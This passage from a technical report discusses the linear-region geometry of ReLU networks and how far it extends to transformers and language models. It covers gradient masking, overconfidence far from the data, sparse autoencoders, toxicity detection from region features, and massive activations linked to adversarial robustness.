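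Gradients can also round to zero without any deliberate defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found this in two trained classifiers for voting data, and an attack with a modified loss overcame the problem. Gradient masking can also occur without flat regions. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a defence with a spiky loss surface, whose many local minima obstructed gradient-based attacks.

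Adversarial training doesn't rule out masking. *Auto-ART* describes work in which even TRADES masked gradients under certain settings.

Fahradyan and colleagues found that their MNIST network became more robust under AutoAttack as local complexity fell, and they found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. However, their l∞ radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.0025, which is less than one brightness level and about a twelfth of the usual 8/255. The result makes masking a less likely explanation for the improvement, but it does not show that the networks are robust to perturbations of the usual size.

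They also tried to change the density directly. Setting the four largest hidden values to zero in a small image classifier raised local complexity from 47.6 to 62.0 and lowered the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing four random values had little effect on either measure. This is better evidence than a correlation, but accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 71.9% to 59.4%. Removing the large values damaged the network in other ways, so the extra boundaries may not be what reduced robustness.

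### Regions that extend to infinity

Far from the data, a region can be unbounded and contain no useful information about the input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier assigns some class a probability near 1 far enough along nearly every direction. Multiplying an input x by an increasing number α traces a straight ray. Every activation region is convex, so the ray cannot leave a region and return to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one.

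In that last region, the scores are α × Vx + a. Unless two classes tie for the largest entry of Vx, the leading class's margin over the others grows linearly with α, so its softmax probability approaches 1. If no two rows of V are identical in any region, the theorem holds for almost every x.

If 1/(1 + e^(−f)) is the probability of the positive class in the four-region network, that probability is 71% at (1, 0.8) and 99.9999% at (10, 8), where f = 13.5. The condition on V fails in the region where both neurons are inactive. Along the ray through (−1, 0), f is always 0.5 and the probability stays at 62%.

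Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by scaling up images of random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. For half of the images, a factor of 1.5 or less was enough for an MNIST network, and 8.1 or less for a CIFAR-10 network. Pixel values are limited to a fixed range, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. But when they returned the scaled noise to that range, the MNIST network was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the images, and the CIFAR-10 network on 99.9%.

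A network can be both confident and locally robust far from its training data. Moving from (1, 0.8) to (10, 8) increases the region radius from 0.141 to 1.41 and the local decision distance from 0.285 to 4.27. The certified radius is therefore ten times as large, although the second input may be far from the training data. A certificate guarantees only that nearby inputs receive the same class, which may be incorrect or even meaningless.

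Training can reduce this overconfidence within the range of real images. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise and on the worst perturbations of that noise within an l∞ radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the share of scaled noise that received confidence above 95% fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, while test error hardly changed. Scaling the noise far enough beyond the allowed range still produced high confidence, as the theorem predicts.

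Removing the problem everywhere requires changing the network's outputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability dominates far from the data. The proof also uses the fact that every ray eventually stays in a single region.

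## Does the analysis carry over to transformers and large language models?

Most of the results so far concern networks whose only nonlinear operation is the ReLU. Large language models are transformers, which contain other nonlinear operations, so a whole transformer is generally not affine on any part of its input space. Some of its components still have linear regions, and researchers have extended the analysis by studying those components separately or approximating the rest.

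A language model splits text into tokens and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. Each layer updates every token's vector in two steps. Attention adds information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network with one hidden layer processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the existing vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token that could come next.

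### Where the affine pieces disappear

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. Its output for a token is a weighted average of the values, in which token j has the weight

e^(q·kⱼ) / (e^(q·k₁) + … + e^(q·k_N)),

apart from a scaling factor in the exponents. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so attention multiplies functions of the input together. The weights also change smoothly, with no point at which a token switches on or off.

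Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, study the limit where an attention head gives all the weight to the token with the highest score. This is a good approximation when one score is clearly ahead. With two tokens, the lower-scoring one gets less than 0.005% of the weight if the scores differ by 10, but 27% if they differ by 1. In the limit, and with the keys fixed, the space of queries divides into convex polyhedra, at most one per token. But the keys also depend on the input, so the boundary q·k₁ = q·k₂ is quadratic in the whole input and usually curved.

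For a simplified transformer with this all-or-nothing attention, ReLU feed-forward layers and no normalisation, Su and Liu find that the maximum number of regions grows like N^(min(H, d − 1) × L), where N is the number of tokens, H the number of heads, d the length of the vectors and L the number of layers. The exponential counts for deep ReLU networks are also maximums, and trained ReLU networks have far fewer regions than those counts.

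Normalisation layers divide a vector by its root mean square, in some versions after subtracting the mean, so scaling the vector slightly does not change the result. An affine function with this property throughout a region must be constant there. Normalisation is not constant on any region, so it has no affine pieces.

The feed-forward layers of recent models differ from ReLU layers too. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) gives their usual form as

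W_d((W_u x) ⊙ σ(W_g x)),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and σ is a smooth function such as GELU or SiLU. With SiLU, the layer is known as SwiGLU. SiLU is z/(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to ReLU far from zero (4.97 at z = 5 and −0.03 at z = −5), but its slope changes gradually. Replacing SiLU with ReLU would restore the sharp switch but not the affine pieces. Where the ReLU is active, the layer would still multiply two linear functions of x.

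### What remains exact and what becomes an approximation

If a transformer's feed-forward layers use plain ReLUs, each layer has exact linear regions in its own input space. All tokens share the same regions, although different tokens usually fall in different ones. With GELU or SwiGLU, we can still record whether each neuron's pre-activation z is positive, as Black and colleagues did for GPT2-small in their work on the polytope lens. At the hyperplane z = 0, z changes sign but the activation function's slope doesn't jump.

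The final layer is also simple, because its scores are affine functions of the vector it receives. The vectors for which a given token scores highest therefore form a convex polyhedron, or cell. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) treats each cell as a concept. The boundaries between cells are decision boundaries, not region boundaries, because the scores have the same slope on both sides. In the language model Phi-2, a linear classifier told animal words from plant words with an error of 11.1% when it used a representation based on the cells, compared with 12.1% and 14.5% for two earlier representations. These differences are smaller than the standard deviation across runs, which was 5 to 6 percentage points. In Gemma-2-2B, one of the earlier representations did better, with an error of 8.7% against 10.8%, but the difference is about as large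 as the standard deviation, roughly 2 points.

Ma and Wolfinger also extend the regions to earlier layers. If the input is a single token, it can attend only to itself, so attention becomes a linear map. The whole transformer is then piecewise affine if it has ReLU layers and no normalisation. For smooth activation functions, they substitute ReLU networks that give nearly the same outputs on a chosen dataset.

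If a smooth activation is replaced with a piecewise linear approximation, the linear regions belong to the approximation, not to the original network. One could approximate GELU with ten straight pieces or with a thousand, and the model's outputs would barely change. But the version with a thousand would have far more boundaries, and the nearest one would be much closer to a given input. One can therefore learn little about a smooth network from region counts and radii unless everyone agrees on the approximation. Measures of how far a function departs from its linear prediction, such as the one Qin and colleagues used for training, do not have this problem.

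For inputs with several tokens, Ma and Wolfinger describe attention as moving a token's vector from one region to another. This view leads to the Geometric Lens, a tool for interpreting hidden vectors. It makes the token attend only to itself in all the remaining layers and reads off the predicted next token. On a dataset about countries, its readings of Phi-2 stayed stable once they reached the correct token. Readings from the older Logit Lens, which applies the final layer directly to the hidden vector, still fluctuated between layers 25 and 32. The Geometric Lens runs the original smooth network, so its results do not depend on the approximation by regions.

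Verification carries over better than region counting does. Verifiers only need upper and lower bounds on each operation, so they can handle transformers, such as the small vision transformers in the 2026 competition.

### Detecting toxic text from region features

Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, classify text using seven numbers computed from the regions of each feed-forward layer. Four summarise the signs of the neurons' pre-activations z: the average over all tokens and neurons, and the minimum, maximum and spread of the tokens' own averages. The other three are the minimum, average and spread of the tokens' distances to the nearest boundary. Llama2-7B has 32 layers, so a text of any length becomes 224 numbers.

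They describe the piecewise affine formula as exact for these models, reasoning that a smooth gate is a ReLU that is on or off with some probability. But that probability changes continuously with the input, so no single affine map holds throughout a region. The seven numbers are still well defined because they depend only on the signs and the hyperplanes.

For the main test, Balestriero and colleagues took non-toxic text from three sources, including 20,000 samples from the Pile, a large text collection. The toxic examples were toxic Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw dataset and the same Pile samples with a toxic sentence inserted at a random place. A linear classifier on the 224 features scored 99.18 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 means every toxic text ranks above every non-toxic one. The best of six existing detectors scored 82.08. A different classifier, using features from only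 the first three layers, scored about 95 and took 0.005 seconds per text.

The inserted sentences make this test easier than it looks, because they interrupt the surrounding text and a classifier could learn to detect the interruption. The non-toxic examples contain no harmless insertions that would rule this out. Testing on the Jigsaw comments alone avoids this problem. On the official test set of the Jigsaw competition, gradient-boosted trees using these features scored 99.88, compared with 98.85 for the leading entry. The features clearly contain information about toxicity, but it is less clear that the geometry matters, since the competing detectors used different language models as well as different features. Balestriero and colleagues expect such heavily condensed features to suit only coarse tasks, such as detecting toxicity or the general subject of a text.

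### An exact linear map at a single input

Within a linear region, the coefficients V and the constant a together reproduce a ReLU network's output, and V also predicts the effect of small changes to the input. For a smooth network, no matrix does both exactly. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) uses a matrix that reproduces the output but does not predict the effect of small changes.

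The method runs a language model on a prompt and freezes three things at the values they take there: the divisor in each normalisation layer, the attention weights, and the gate in each feed-forward layer. What remains is linear in the token embeddings. The output vector is then

y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + J_k x_k,

with one matrix for each token. These matrices reproduced the outputs of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of about 10^−6 in 32-bit arithmetic. Golden applied the method to models as large as a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

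A single SiLU neuron shows that such a map can be exact at one input and inaccurate nearby. At z = 2 the neuron outputs 1.762, and freezing the factor 1/(1 + e^(−z)) at its value there gives the linear map 0.881z, which matches that output. At z = 2.1 the neuron outputs 1.871 but the map gives 1.850, because the neuron's slope at z = 2 is 1.09 and the map's is only 0.881. Golden likewise states that the matrices hold only at the exact input and may be very different a short distance away.

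Exactness at one input is also easy to achieve. For a single token, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y whatever the network does in between. The freezing approach doesn't give a unique matrix either. SwiGLU is the product of W_u x, W_g x and the sigmoid of W_g x. The method freezes the last two, but freezing W_u x and the sigmoid instead would give a different matrix that is just as exact. The small error therefore confirms the calculation but doesn't show that these matrices are the right explanation.

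The argument for using these matrices is based on what they contain. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden broke the matrices down into their strongest components and looked up the tokens nearest to each one. Only a few components were large, and in the later layers many of them corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway", "exit" and "Golden". Those in the early layers were unintelligible.

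Golden also computed a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its effect into a middle layer while the model processed other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that the matrix contains something the model can use, although the evidence is only a few examples. These results are not evidence about adversarial robustness, which depends on how the output changes as the input changes.

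### Sparse autoencoders do have linear regions

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each of a language model's hidden vectors x as a long list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs it:

x̂ = W_dec ρ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec.

Three common choices for ρ are ReLU, JumpReLU (which sets every value below a threshold to zero) and TopK (which keeps only the K largest values). *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that all three make the autoencoder exactly piecewise affine, whatever activation function the language model uses. Each region corresponds to a set of active features. With JumpReLU or TopK, the autoencoder's output can jump at a region boundary, unlike the outputs of the other networks in this report.

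With TopK and d features, there are at most C(d, K) regions. In each region, every feature the autoencoder keeps has a higher value than every feature it drops. These conditions are linear inequalities, so the regions are convex. The inputs that activate a single feature form a union of such regions, as *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) points out. This union is a half-space for ReLU and JumpReLU, but it may not be convex for TopK. For example, with three features and K = 2, a feature is active everywhere except where its value is the lowest.

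This structure helps explain why making an autoencoder interpretable can reduce its accuracy. Budd and colleagues prove that the most accurate piecewise affine autoencoder would use a separate set of directions in each region, chosen to follow the greatest variation in that region's data. The first number in its code would then mean something different in each region. A sparse autoencoder uses the same list of directions everywhere, which makes its codes comparable across regions but its reconstructions less accurate. On 100 points in three clusters, its error was lower than the error from replacing each point with the centre of its cluster, but higher than the error from also fitting one direction per cluster.

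The regions describe the autoencoder, and they explain the language model only as far as the autoencoder's features do. Budd and colleagues cite an experiment by Heap and colleagues in which features from transformers with random weights scored about as high on interpretability as features from a trained model.

### Large activations that push boundaries away

Fahradyan and colleagues provide the closest link between region geometry and robustness in transformers. They study massive activations, a few values in a hidden vector that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In their small GPT, these values reach about 6,000. They argue that massive activations cause region migration, in which region boundaries move away from the data late in training, alongside delayed robustness.

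Their proposition concerns one layer of ReLU neurons. Suppose that entry k of the layer's input x is so large that all the other entries together have a length below η|x_k|, for some η between 0 and 1. Suppose also that every neuron's weight on that entry, w_k, is larger in size than η‖w_rest‖, where w_rest contains its other weights. Then x is more than δ from every neuron's hyperplane whenever

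|x_k| > (δ‖w‖ + |b|) / (|w_k| − η‖w_rest‖)

for every neuron. The proof splits z into three parts: w_k x_k, the contribution of the other entries, and the bias b. The second part is at most η|x_k| × ‖w_rest‖, so it can cancel only some of the first. What is left grows in proportion to |x_k|. For instance, if w_k = 0.6, ‖w_rest‖ = 0.8, b = 0.5, η = 0.1 and x_k = 100, then |z| is at least 100 × (0.6 − 0.08) − 0.5 = 51.5. The weight vector has length 1, so the hyperplane is at least 51.5 away.

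A theorem extends this to a ReLU network with residual connections, where each layer adds its output to its input. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a large positive entry cannot shrink from one layer to the next. But a perturbation of size δ can grow by a factor of up to 1 + α per layer, where α is the largest norm of any weight matrix. The entry must be large enough that the enlarged perturbation cannot cross any hyperplane. With α = 1, the margin required in the eighth layer is 128δ.

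The condition on the weights is hard to meet because it applies to every neuron. In a layer of 200 neurons, each with 200 random Gaussian weights, one neuron will typically have a w_k so close to zero that the massive activation must be about 2,000 times the length of the vector of all the other entries. Trained weights may meet the condition more easily. If only a few neurons fail it, the argument still applies to the rest, which would be enough to lower the density of boundaries.

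The theory leaves out attention and normalisation, as Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge. Normalisation may be the smaller gap, because dividing a vector by a positive number does not change the sign of z in a layer without biases, so the argument for a single layer still holds. Attention is harder to account for, because it mixes the vectors of different tokens with weights that depend on the perturbation.

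### What the experiments found

Fahradyan and colleagues tracked massive activations, local complexity and accuracy under attack through training. Their networks were a residual fully connected network on MNIST, a ResNet18 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a larger vision transformer on Imagenette, a small GPT on Shakespeare's works, and the Pythia language models on the Pile. In each case, massive activations grew while local complexity fell and robustness rose. In Pythia, this happened relatively early in training, rather than long after accuracy had levelled off. They suggest this is because Pythia's dataset is much larger.

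Massive activations appear in the vectors the model uses to make predictions, as the theory would require. A vision transformer classifies an image from the vector of one special token, and the massive activations are in that vector. A GPT predicts the next token from every position, and every token's vector contains them. Llama 2 does not follow this pattern, so the explanation may not apply to all language models. Layer normalisation did not prevent the late rise in robustness, whereas batch normalisation did in the earlier experiments by Humayun and colleagues.

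Fahradyan and colleagues also repeated their suppression test, which sets the largest values to zero, on two language models. The table shows next-token accuracy, the share of predictions (correct or not) that stayed the same under attack, and local complexity.

| Model | Values set to zero | Accuracy | Unchanged under attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
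| Small GPT | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| Small GPT | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Zeroing the largest values clearly brings boundaries closer. In the last layer of the MNIST network, it also raised the number of regions in a plane from 3,083 to 4,558. The GPT lost more than half of its accuracy, which makes the effect on robustness harder to interpret, as with the image classifier. A damaged model probably has smaller gaps between its top scores, so an attack could change its predictions more easily even if no boundary had moved. In the MNIST network, the large values also appear in different positions for different digits, so zeroing them removes information about the class.

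The random control does not settle this, since removing a few ordinary values hardly changes the vector. A better control would damage the model equally without changing the massive activations. Earlier work by Sun and colleagues, which Fahradyan and colleagues cite, found that setting massive activations to their average value barely affected performance. Another test could start from that version, shift the values gradually, and adjust the later biases to preserve the scores on ordinary text. If robustness still fell as the boundaries got closer, the boundaries would be a more likely cause.

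### Perturbed embeddings are not reworded prompts

The attacks on the GPT and Pythia models changed the token embeddings directly, by up to 0.01 in the GPT and 0.001 in Pythia 160M. Fahradyan and colleagues ran Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, only on images, so gradient masking is harder to rule out for the language results than for the image results. Pythia is also not robust in absolute terms, since the attack changed more than 93% of the intact 160M model's predictions.

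A user can't make such perturbations by typing. Each token has one embedding, and a slightly altered embedding usually belongs to no token. Golden defends matrices that hold at a single input on similar grounds, noting that real prompts reach only separate points in the embedding space. Replacing a word with a synonym moves the input from one of these points to another, and a paraphrase can also change the number and order of the tokens. A model's output could therefore be stable under every small change to the embeddings and still change when the prompt is reworded.
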